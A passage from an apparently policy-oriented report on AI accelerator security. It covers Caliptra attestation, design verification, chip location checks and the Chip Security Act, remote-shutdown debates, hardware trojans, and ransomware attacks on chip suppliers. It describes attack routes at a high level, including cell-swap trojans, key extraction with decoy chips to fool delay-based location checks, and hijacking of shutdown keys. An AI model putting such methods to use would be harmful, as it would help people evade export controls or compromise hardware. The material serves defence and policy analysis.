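On the genuine chip, the second step is 412 × 37 + 958 = 16,202, which leaves 202. The third image is identical on both chips, but the registers still end at 681 and 816, because every value depends on all the earlier ones. The order also matters, so starting the first two genuine images in reverse would leave the register at 953 after the third.

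The toy rule is flawed because an attacker who could supply a third image with a measurement of 72 would bring the altered chip back to 681. The real hash, SHA-384, prevents this because nobody can in practice find such an image. Caliptra also has 32 registers and divides the stages among them, while the example uses only one.

Every legitimate update also changes the value, so a change does not prove an attack, and each approved version needs its own reference value.

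Updating firmware without a restart can also hide the fact that a chip ran a vulnerable version. Suppose a chip moves from version A to B to C while running, and the chipmaker then discovers a serious hole in B. A register that holds only the current version would show C, just as it would on a chip that skipped B. Caliptra therefore also keeps cumulative registers, whose values are calculated from every update since the last restart. The operator can check a log of the updates by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with the register. The log itself needs no protection, because an edited log would produce a different value. If an attacker exploited B, the altered firmware could change measurements kept in ordinary memory, but it could not remove B from the cumulative register.

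Caliptra's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package, so Caliptra alone does not meet the SL5 draft's tamper requirement. It also relies on the rest of the chip to send it accurate measurements. The specification lists manipulation of those measurements as an attack but leaves the countermeasure entry blank. A chip designer who adds Caliptra to an accelerator still has to secure the code and wiring around it.

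### Checking the design before manufacture

Designers look for security flaws while the chip is still a set of files. Specialists list what an attacker would want, work out possible routes to it and read the design for weaknesses. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to review Caliptra version 0.9 in August and September 2023, partly to check that attackers could not bypass the firmware checks. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the read-only boot code, the first changeable code and the main firmware. The review did not include the circuit design, but later project slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) list outside audits of the circuitry.

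Reviewers can miss things, so engineers also simulate the chip by running the design as a program and feeding it test inputs. Simulation only shows how the design behaves for those inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property, such as "no request without permission reaches the memory controller", holds for every possible input. However, the proof covers only the properties engineers wrote down and the design as they modelled it. The work also grows quickly with the size of the circuit, so designers tend to reserve formal verification for small, critical blocks. The index of Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* lists proofs for the ECC block, which handles one type of digital signature, and testing overviews for most of the other cryptographic blocks.

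AI tools can take over some of this work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated workflow based on language models on one module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The module receives the requests that configure the rest of the accelerator. The workflow listed the parts worth protecting, matched them to a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses and identified a possible flaw, that the module did not check who was sending a request. It then wrote a test plan and the test code.

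The simulation sent 31 requests without proof of permission. They included writes to memory-related units, a read, a scan of 18 addresses and eight writes in quick succession. The module accepted all 31 and forwarded 30 (29 writes and one read) to their intended units. It routed the remaining request, which was sent to an unused address, to a dummy unit. The workflow produced three possible remedies: control access before requests reach the module, add a label identifying the sender, or accept a request only after checking its authorisation.

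The result is correct, but an engineer who read the request format would have expected it. None of the 50 bits in an NVDLA request identifies the sender or its privileges, so the module could not check either. Hasan and colleagues say this is a vulnerability only if an untrusted program can reach the module in a finished chip, which depends on what the designer builds around it. They did not compare the workflow with human engineers or report how many false alarms it raises. The study therefore shows that such a workflow can run from start to finish on one module, but not that it finds flaws people would miss.

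It also shows that simulation cannot practically test every possible request. Fifty bits allow about 1.1 quadrillion different requests, and trying each one at a million per second would take more than 35 years. Thirty-one tests are enough to show that a check is missing, but if the designer then added one, the same tests would come nowhere near showing that it always works. A formal proof is worth the effort for that purpose.

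Hasan and colleagues' survey describes several tools that use language models to write properties for formal verification. A model can write a property that is wrong, or one that is true but rules out nothing. The proof software will catch an invalid proof, but an engineer still has to judge whether the property is the right one. A buyer should therefore ask a chipmaker which properties it has proved and for which blocks, since "formally verified" can mean very little without that list.

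### Open and closed designs

Most of an accelerator is proprietary, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to keep it that way. An open root of trust lets them publish the part that outsiders most need to rely on. According to slides presented at Hot Chips (2023), a chip industry conference, openness builds trust and leaves less for each chipmaker to verify and audit. The project's public pages also give CHIPS Alliance issue lists and security advisories for each part of the design, so a buyer can see what people have found and how the maintainers responded. Petrie and Aarne similarly propose dedicated security blocks, separate from the rest of the chip, that the designer opens to outside audit.

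Closed designs can also be good. Rambus' *Going Beyond the Requirements of a Root of Trust for Measurement* describes a commercial root-of-trust core that serves the same uses as Caliptra and some others. A buyer can ask for an independent review under a confidentiality agreement, but usually has to trust the reviewer's summary. Secrecy may slow attackers, though probably not the most capable states, which can steal design files or take a chip apart.

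Open designs also carry risks. A flaw in a widely copied design affects every chip that contains it, and owners cannot patch the read-only code. Publishing a design does not prove that a particular chip contains it unchanged. The CHIPS Alliance intends designers to adopt its code without modification, but leaves them responsible for the chip's physical layout, integration at the foundry and certification.

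On balance, the open design is the better choice for a root of trust, because the block is small enough for outsiders to examine properly and its purpose is to convince them that the chip can be trusted. The argument is weaker for the compute cores, which are much larger and contain most of what a chipmaker wants to hide from competitors. A founding company's chips do not necessarily contain Caliptra. ABI Research, an industry analysis firm, wrote ahead of 2026 that no vendor had announced a specific product line with it, though the firm expected progress that year. Buyers can ask a supplier which version of Caliptra, if any, is in a particular chip and what the designer changed.

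### What the protections cost

Security features vary greatly in how much chip area they need and how much they affect performance. The CHIPS Alliance expects Caliptra to take up less than one square millimetre, while a large accelerator die covers several hundred. Caliptra works mainly when the chip starts, updates or signs something, and it does not process the data passing between chips, so it should barely affect training speed. Encrypted links, by contrast, handle every byte that accelerators exchange. They need extra circuitry at each connection and may add delay. Thiergart and colleagues give no figures for this delay, so an operator should ask for measurements on its own kind of workload before making the feature a condition of purchase.

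Tamper protection may be the most inconvenient feature for operators. Petrie and Aarne want any enclosure to work with existing cooling, allow maintenance and rarely raise false alarms. False alarms matter most if the response is to disable the chip permanently, since one faulty sensor could then destroy a working accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% for the hardware they propose in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level support. On a billion dollars of accelerators, that means $10–20 million, $50 million and $200 million. These figures are not estimates of what the features would cost.

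Delay is often what chipmakers are least willing to accept. When product generations follow each other quickly, a few extra months of security work can cost more in lost sales than the circuitry itself, so a late or complicated request is easy to drop. Ready-made blocks help, but they also take time to develop. Caliptra's developers released its first specification in 2022, and Shah (2024), in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, reported the completion in April 2024 of version 1.0, which covered identity and measurement. Bryankel (2025), in *Caliptra 2.1*, announced a fuller security subsystem on Microsoft's behalf in October 2025, with stronger key management and cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. A designer whose chip was close to tapeout by then would have had to delay it or use an older version.

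A buyer with limited influence should therefore ask for a short list of features it can test. Thiergart and colleagues suggest testing a sample of chips before accepting them, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. For a frontier developer, memory isolation controlled by the accelerator is probably the first feature to press for, because it blocks an attack that can be carried out remotely after breaking into the host. Tapping a link or opening a chip, by contrast, requires getting into the building. A small rental company can choose among finished chips and refuse those that lack a hardware identity, signed firmware or attestation.

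## Deciding whether chips should report their location or accept remote shutdown

Governments also want chip designers to add features that don't always suit the companies buying the chips. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful accelerators to China, but smugglers evade the controls. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Members of Congress from both parties therefore want exported chips to report their location. Some researchers would also let a chipmaker or regulator slow or stop a chip remotely. NVIDIA has publicly refused to build in such a control, and China has questioned whether the company has already done so.

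The dispute is hard to follow because people use "backdoor" for several different things:

| Function | Does the owner know? | Who can use it? | Can the owner turn it off? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoor | No | Whoever planted it, and anyone else who finds it | Only after discovering it | Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines |
| Disclosed remote control | Yes | An outside party, such as the chipmaker or a regulator | No, or only by giving up the chip | Firmware that stops working unless a regulator renews its licence |
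| Owner's management function | Yes | The owner's staff | Yes | The BMC |

A location check reveals where a chip is but does not by itself let anyone control it. It can become part of a remote shutdown system if the chip is built to stop working when the check fails.

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track a chip. The signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. IAPS recommends timing a signed reply instead. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from a holder of that key and is not an old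 recording. The server also measures how long the reply took, and since light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, this limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in km = round-trip time in ms ÷ 2 × 200

Each millisecond of round trip therefore adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. IAPS works through two cases with a landmark in Osaka and real network measurements. The round trip to a chip in Tokyo takes 9.33 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes Tokyo but not China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the round trip takes 48.48 milliseconds and the limit grows to 4,848 kilometres, which covers Japan and most of China.

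The slow reply means the chip could be in China but does not prove that it is, since a congested line in Tokyo could cause the same delay. Public internet routes can be so indirect that the result is worthless. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply slower than 200 milliseconds cannot rule out any location.

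A smuggler can easily add delay, but that only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. To pass as a chip in Tokyo, a chip in Shanghai has to respond faster. Private fibre avoids detours and congestion, but light travels no faster in it. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the round trip would take 13.6 milliseconds even over straight fibre. Radio and laser signals travel closer to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, a 9.33-millisecond round trip could cover a distance of 1,400 kilometres each way, just enough to reach Shanghai. Regulators could base the limit on this higher speed, but IAPS expects that the stricter test would often fail to clear chips that are where they should be, perhaps more than half the time.

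### What a quick reply leaves open

A quick reply proves that a device holding the chip's key is nearby. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that NVIDIA did not design its key protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. Someone with laboratory equipment might extract the key, leave a decoy near the landmark to answer for the chip, and ship the real chip elsewhere.

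One proposal is to identify each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. The test makes parts of the chip race each other and records the order in which they finish. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and running the test twice identified it every time. But the method is a long way from replacing keys. It was tried on only 24 GPUs, and each run took about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal delays that reveal location. An attacker who made the test run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres.

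Attackers can also target the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of them shifted a chip's estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Even without tampering, a location check does not show who is using the chip or for what, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting accelerators in Malaysia over the internet. A chip also cannot respond while it is in a warehouse or on a ship.

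Physical inspections can also be fooled. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers to replace machines that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm assistant during the inspection. The replicas could not have signed a reply to a delay check, which is a good reason to use both methods. Avellar and Grunewald propose running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

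CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion. It favours delay checks backed by inspections, because they would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Japan or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

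Location reporting would have a modest cost. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. Recent NVIDIA chips already contain a signing key, so location reporting, unlike most features in the SL5 draft, does not require a new chip design, although protecting the key better would.

### The Chip Security Act

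Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties brought a matching bill to the House. The act would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion, but it leaves the choice of mechanism open. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of the chips, replies to landmark servers, and other methods the Secretary of Commerce might accept.

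The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, while Transformer reported 180 days for the original. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the revised bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The objection is fair, especially after the Supermicro case.

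Negotiators then put the act into the annual defence bill, whose text Congress released on 8 December 2026. The next day, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill still had to go to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that Bloomberg expected it to pass within days.

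Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the act involves a kill switch, a function for disabling a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety's page defending the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing limits what a chip can do outside a permitted area.) The Center overstates the clause by calling it a prohibition. The clause stops officials from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one.

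The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment, but the company's later behaviour fits his account.

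### The H20 dispute and NVIDIA's own software

NVIDIA designed the H20 accelerator for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to meet American export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies for NVIDIA's chips, but it published no technical evidence. Even if the experts were right, that would show only that someone could build such functions, not that the H20 contained them.

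NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them. The denial is plausible, since a company caught hiding a backdoor would lose customers everywhere. But most of the chip's design is secret, so neither Chinese nor American buyers can check whether NVIDIA or the regulator is right. According to Transformer, NVIDIA's underlying worry is losing the trust of foreign customers, who might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if they thought American chips were under surveillance.

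NVIDIA has since started checking locations itself. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring accelerators across data centres that could also indicate which country they were in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool to verify the location and identity of their chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the free, open-source tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates location from server data and network delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News noted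 that NVIDIA had not given a start date for the requirement.

This is consistent with NVIDIA's refusal of kill switches, because the company presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to monitor chips, not to disable them. But the tool began as a way to help owners manage their chips, and these customers must let it openly report to an outside party if they want NVIDIA's approval.

### Commands and expiring licences

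Proposals for remote shutdown mostly come from researchers who want to enforce export rules or international agreements on AI. IAPS suggests that a chip that cannot verify its location could stop working, or run with slower links to other chips until its owner explains why. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep operating. For the strictest agreements, they also want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator if someone tampers with it.

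An expiring licence works better against smugglers than a shutdown command. A smuggler can block a command by disconnecting the chip from outside networks, but a chip without a renewed licence stops by itself. But anyone who blocks renewals can stop lawful owners' chips too. If a licence lasts 30 days and chips renew it daily, an attacker has to keep the renewal service down for a month to stop lawful owners' chips, and a smuggler gets at most a month's use from a stolen chip. A shorter licence gives the smuggler less use of the chip, but it also gives lawful owners less time to deal with an outage.

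### Whether every remote control becomes a target

NVIDIA's objection to kill switches is an instance of a general argument:

1. A remote shutdown function gives whoever commands it power over every chip that has it.
2. Only secret keys, and the code that checks them, separate a legitimate command from an attacker's.
3. Power over so many valuable machines will attract the most capable attackers, who can steal keys and find flaws.
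4. Owners cannot remove a function built into the chip, so one theft or flaw could expose them for years.

On this view, chips are safer without the function, however good the reasons for adding it. Some evidence supports the third premise. Attackers already target the BMC, which belongs to the server's owner and can switch the server off. NVIDIA's own historical example, the Clipper chip, is less apt because it is better evidence that people can evade such controls than that outsiders can hijack them. Clipper was a US government encryption chip from 1993 that let officials recover users' keys, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat that access.

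One way to reduce the risk from hijacking is to limit what the function can do. Someone who hijacks a location check could learn roughly where a chip is or send investigators to the wrong company, but could not stop a training run. Slowing a chip's links could harm a frontier developer nearly as much as switching the chip off, because large training runs depend on those links.

Another option is to divide the keys among several parties. Petrie and Aarne want chips to accept updates to their rules only when enough named parties approve. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, any three can order a shutdown, and an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key.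 If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. This advantage disappears if the holders all use the same vulnerable software, or if the attacker finds a flaw in the code that counts approvals.

Requiring the owner's consent answers the fourth premise, because the owner can switch the function off. But it also defeats the function's purpose, because a smuggler would switch it off right away. Consent works better for location checks. If an owner stops replying, the regulator has a reason to investigate, and no one's machine is put at risk.

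Open review raises the chance that someone finds a flaw before an attacker does, and it makes it harder to disguise a hidden function as a disclosed one. Petrie and Aarne would make their whole system open source for this reason, though it would have the same limits as an open root of trust such as Caliptra.

Operators already face a similar risk, which somewhat weakens the argument against remote shutdown. Anyone who stole a chipmaker's signing key could produce firmware that disables its accelerators. But operators decide when to install an update and can test it on a few machines first, and a compulsory shutdown removes that safeguard. For an operator's own security, the argument therefore holds against shutdown that an outsider controls, even with divided keys and open review. A government might still accept the risk to enforce a treaty, but it should weigh the risk to lawful owners in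 that decision.

Location replies are a much smaller concession than remote shutdown, and an operator outside the United States may soon have little choice about them. The replies must leave the data centre, which is in tension with the advice to block unexpected outgoing connections. The operator can restrict this traffic to signed replies sent to named landmark servers, and can ask who else will see the results. A facility that keeps its accelerators off outside networks cannot send replies and would have to accept inspections instead.

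## Protecting chip designs, factories and suppliers

A root of trust or a memory barrier protects a model only if the factory builds the chip as designed. No update can remove a hardware trojan, because it is part of the circuitry. The confirmed attacks on the chip industry have instead been thefts of files and ransomware that stopped suppliers from shipping.

### Where someone could insert a trojan

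None of the many companies involved in making a chip can see the whole supply chain, according to a talk by Qualcomm's Daniel O'Loughlin, as summarized by SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip manufacturing.

An attacker's earliest chance to tamper with a chip is in the blocks of circuitry that its designers license from other companies. An employee of the licensing company, or an intruder in its network, could add circuitry to a block that many designers then copy into their chips. An attacker could also tamper with design software so that it adds circuitry after engineers have finished reviewing the design.

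The finished layout is also vulnerable to tampering. Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one job, such as inverting a signal. The layout file records which cell goes where. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who swaps one cell in the file for another from the same library. The attacker could intercept the file on its way to the foundry, break into the foundry's file storage, or work at the foundry. One person with access to the files could make the swap, and the production line would run as usual.

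Foundries print each layer of a chip using patterned plates called masks, which an attacker could tamper with at the mask maker or in transit. A hostile foundry could also change the chemical treatment of individual transistors without changing their shape. At the packaging plant, an attacker could replace a die or add one.

O'Loughlin calls trojans a real and escalating risk, but SEMI's summary gives no example of one.

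### What each check compares

Factories test every chip for accidental defects. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that engineers generate these tests from the clean design to catch particular kinds of fault, such as a wire stuck at one value. The tests aren't designed to detect extra behaviour that the designer never intended.

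A trojan can also stay inactive until a rare trigger occurs. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number on an internal connection, a tester trying a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Self-tests built into the chip can miss trojans too. They condense a long series of the chip's outputs into a short signature and compare it with the expected one. Different outputs can give the same signature, so a skilled attacker can design a change that still passes.

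Other methods compare different things:

| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review and formal proof | Design files with the specification | Covers nothing that happens after tapeout |
| Functional testing | A chip's outputs with those the clean design should give | Misses rare triggers |
| Power and timing measurements | A chip's electrical behaviour with a known good chip or a simulation | Normal variation between chips can hide a small trojan |
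| Electron microscope images | The circuits of a sample chip with the layout or a known good chip | Destroys the sample, and some cells look alike |
| X-ray imaging | An intact chip with the layout | The sharpest images need a particle accelerator |
| Detection circuits on the chip | The chip's structure or behaviour with what the designer intended | The factory could alter the detector too |

If an attacker altered the masks, it is hard to find a known good chip to compare against, because every chip made from those masks has the same trojan. Comparing the chip with the layout works better, but only for changes made after the designer finished the layout. If the trojan came in with a licensed block, it is in the layout too, and the chip will match.

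### A test on four generations of chips

The best public test of the microscope method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) manufacturing generations. Smaller numbers mean newer, finer circuitry. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and the original design files.

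Nobody could rebuild the finished chips with trojans in them, so Moos altered the design files. He made ten changes per chip, 40 in total, among 3.4 million cells. In four of the ten, he relabelled working cells as filler, which only occupies spare space, so that the real chip seemed to contain added circuitry. In the other six, he changed a cell's label in the file so that it no longer matched the cell on the chip, as if the cell had been swapped. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

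Researchers removed the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer of circuitry, photographed it in thousands of pieces with an electron microscope, then joined the images and laid the design over them. Their software looked for added cells by checking for vias, the small metal contacts between layers, in places that should have held only filler. It looked for swapped cells by comparing each cell with another that had the same label.

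| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all of them swapped cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms. Debris or dust affected 161 cells, and Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that one speck can cover a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. On that chip, only seven of the 367 places the software flagged were real changes. The misses are a more serious problem than the false alarms, because a person can check 367 places in a day or two, while a single missed cell swap may be enough for an attack.

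Puschner thought the results justified "cautious optimism", and the team expected better microscopes, clean rooms and machine learning to overcome the remaining shortcomings. Dorschel and colleagues tested this on the same images and found that better images alone won't be enough.

They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then scored pairs of cells that do different jobs but have the same width. The score is the share of vias that line up, so 1 means the via patterns are identical. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.50 for 28 nm. The 28 nm library had five pairs with a perfect score, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

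Their improved software caught all 40 of the original changes, including the three that the first team missed. But Moos had chosen his changes at random, and a real attacker would swap cells that look alike. To show what such an attacker could achieve, Dorschel and colleagues took the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor, and swapped two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. In simulation, the processor then treated every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chips. Anyone who tested whether the processor refuses a forbidden operation would also notice this trojan. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more swapped cells, which would give inspectors more to find.

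As a defence, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs. This made the chip only 0.013% larger and worsened its timing and power use by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but no legitimate cell in the design would look like it, so the swap would be visible in the images. A chip designer can do this once for each cell library, and a frontier developer negotiating with a chipmaker could reasonably ask for it.

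### Newer chips and packages with several dies

TSMC began mass production at 28 nm in 2011, and leading accelerators now use processes several generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike as they shrink. This is plausible because tighter packing forces more regular shapes, but their study included only one library at 28 nm and none at smaller sizes.

Chip size is a more certain obstacle. The team photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip in 36 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about three years to photograph an accelerator die of 700 square millimetres, and the software would raise some 260,000 false alarms. Finer circuits would need sharper images and probably more time. Purpose-built microscopes are faster. Inspectors could also check only critical blocks such as the root of trust, but an attacker would then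 have reason to put the trojan elsewhere.

The number of chips inspectors need to cut open depends on the attack. A change to the layout or the masks appears in every chip made from them, so one sample is enough. If someone altered only 1% of the chips, say by substituting dies at the packaging plant, cutting open ten would give about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. A 95% chance would require cutting open 299.

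In a package with several dies, such as the Rubin GPU, inspectors would also have to check each die and the connections between them. TSMC's newest processes also make inspection harder by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, the side the researchers photographed. The 2023 result is good evidence that inspection can work on older and simpler chips, including many of the small controllers on a server board, but weak evidence that anyone could rule out tampering in a whole modern accelerator.

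For that reason, it makes sense to spend first on controlling who can change the files. Dorschel and colleagues put authenticated file transfer, strict access limits and a traceable record of changes ahead of any inspection. If the designer signs the layout and the foundry checks the signature before making masks, an attacker who intercepts the file cannot change it undetected. The signature does not stop an employee who can alter the file after the check.

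### Confirmed attacks on the industry

In August 2018, a virus entered TSMC's factories through a machine the company was installing. TSMC initially estimated the cost at about 3% of that quarter's revenue. More recent cases show that attackers can do a lot of harm without tampering with the chips themselves.

MKS Instruments, an American company that makes lasers, vacuum gauges and power systems for chipmaking machines, discovered ransomware on its systems on 3 February 2023 and had to suspend work at some sites. In mid-February Applied Materials, which builds chipmaking machines, warned that an attack on one of its suppliers would cost it $250 million in sales that quarter. It did not name the supplier, but the industry understood it to be MKS. At the end of the month MKS told investors to expect about $200 million less revenue for the quarter, a smaller drop than Applied Materials had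 forecast for itself.

In June 2023, criminals using the name LockBit demanded $70 million after breaking into Kinmax, a Taiwanese company that supplied TSMC with computer hardware. Kinmax said the attackers had taken information about how it set up systems for customers. TSMC said its operations and customer data were unaffected, and it stopped exchanging data with Kinmax. The criminals based their demand on what they thought TSMC's name was worth, so the figure does not measure the damage they did.

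The 2025 case at TSMC involved insiders. That August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of the company's 2 nm process, then its most advanced. According to the prosecutors, a former TSMC engineer had moved to the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, and asked former colleagues for information that would help his new employer's etching machines qualify for TSMC's production lines. In December the prosecutors also charged the branch for failing to prevent the theft. TSMC's monitoring detected unusual access to files, but only after the employees had seen the secrets. Such a loss is hard to price because TSMC still has the information but loses part of its lead.

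The attack on Advantest is probably the most important for AI hardware of those made public in 2026. The Japanese company makes machines that test finished chips, including AI accelerators. *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that ransomware hit the company in February and that in October it was notifying people whose personal information the hackers had taken. The known loss is modest, but the attack matters because an intruder who could change the software on Advantest's testers might affect which chips pass. No public evidence suggests that this happened.

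Two attacks late in the year involved better-known companies but apparently did less harm to production. HardverFokusz.hu's *Hackerek törték fel a TSMC felhőszolgáltatóját* (2026) reported in November that hackers had broken into a cloud provider used by TSMC, published 6.9 gigabytes of data with about 46,000 employee records, and asked for three bitcoins. In early December, Foxconn confirmed an attack on its servers. *Foxconn Confirms Server Hack Amid $15 Million Extortion Attempt* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a group called WhiteArmor claimed to have 55 gigabytes of employee and supplier data. *Foxconn confirms cyberattack following threat actor breach claim* (Jones, 2026) adds that the company expected no material effect on its operations or finances.

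No one has publicly reported an altered chip in any of these cases. But intruders can use stolen files to prepare a later attack, because a list of employees helps them write convincing messages, and a chip layout shows them where a trojan would fit.

### SEMI's rules for factory machines

Chipmaking machines contain ordinary computers, often running Windows or Linux. According to SEMI's *Legacy software is not an IT issue*, suppliers of many operating systems stop issuing security fixes after four to six years, while the machine is still valuable. A factory can't simply replace the operating system, because the machine's own software depends on it.

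SEMI published two cybersecurity standards for chipmaking equipment in early 2022. A task force led by people from TSMC and ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute, wrote one of them, E187, as a minimum for new equipment. Toolmakers must meet its requirements in four areas before shipping: a supported operating system, network security, malware protection on the machine itself, and monitoring, which includes keeping security records.

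E188 is meant to keep malware out when people deliver or service a machine, old or new. For example, a toolmaker's technician replacing a failed hard drive in an etching machine needs a controlled way to connect to the network or plug in a memory stick, and must follow a set procedure for restoring the machine. The procedure includes scanning for malware and known vulnerabilities and reporting the results in a standard form. Such a procedure might have caught the virus at TSMC in 2018. A third standard, E191, followed in October 2024. SEMI says the first version of E191 sets out how a machine reports its operating system, down to the build number, so that the factory can find machines running outdated ones.

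All three standards are voluntary until a customer makes them a condition of purchase. A contract requirement is a far stronger incentive than a recommendation. According to Chung's *Fortifying the Future*, TSMC and SEMI began a guide to E187 in 2022, and the standard became a requirement in procurement contracts in 2023. Chung works for TXOne, a security vendor that sells products for meeting these standards. The standards protect the factory's computers, but they would not stop an employee with legitimate access from swapping a cell in a layout.

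### NIST's profile and the industry consortium

NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework is a list of goals that any organisation can adopt, from assigning responsibility to recovering after an attack. A profile adapts those goals to one industry. Lynn, Baks and colleagues (2025) drafted one for chipmaking, *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile*. Its authors include staff of IBM, Applied Materials, Texas Instruments and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. NIST took comments on the draft until July 2025. NIST's *Now Open for Public Comment* (2025) describes the profile as voluntary and risk-based, so each company decides how far to go after assessing its own risks. The profile gives a chipmaker and its suppliers one set of goals to discuss, whereas E187 specifies what a toolmaker should build.

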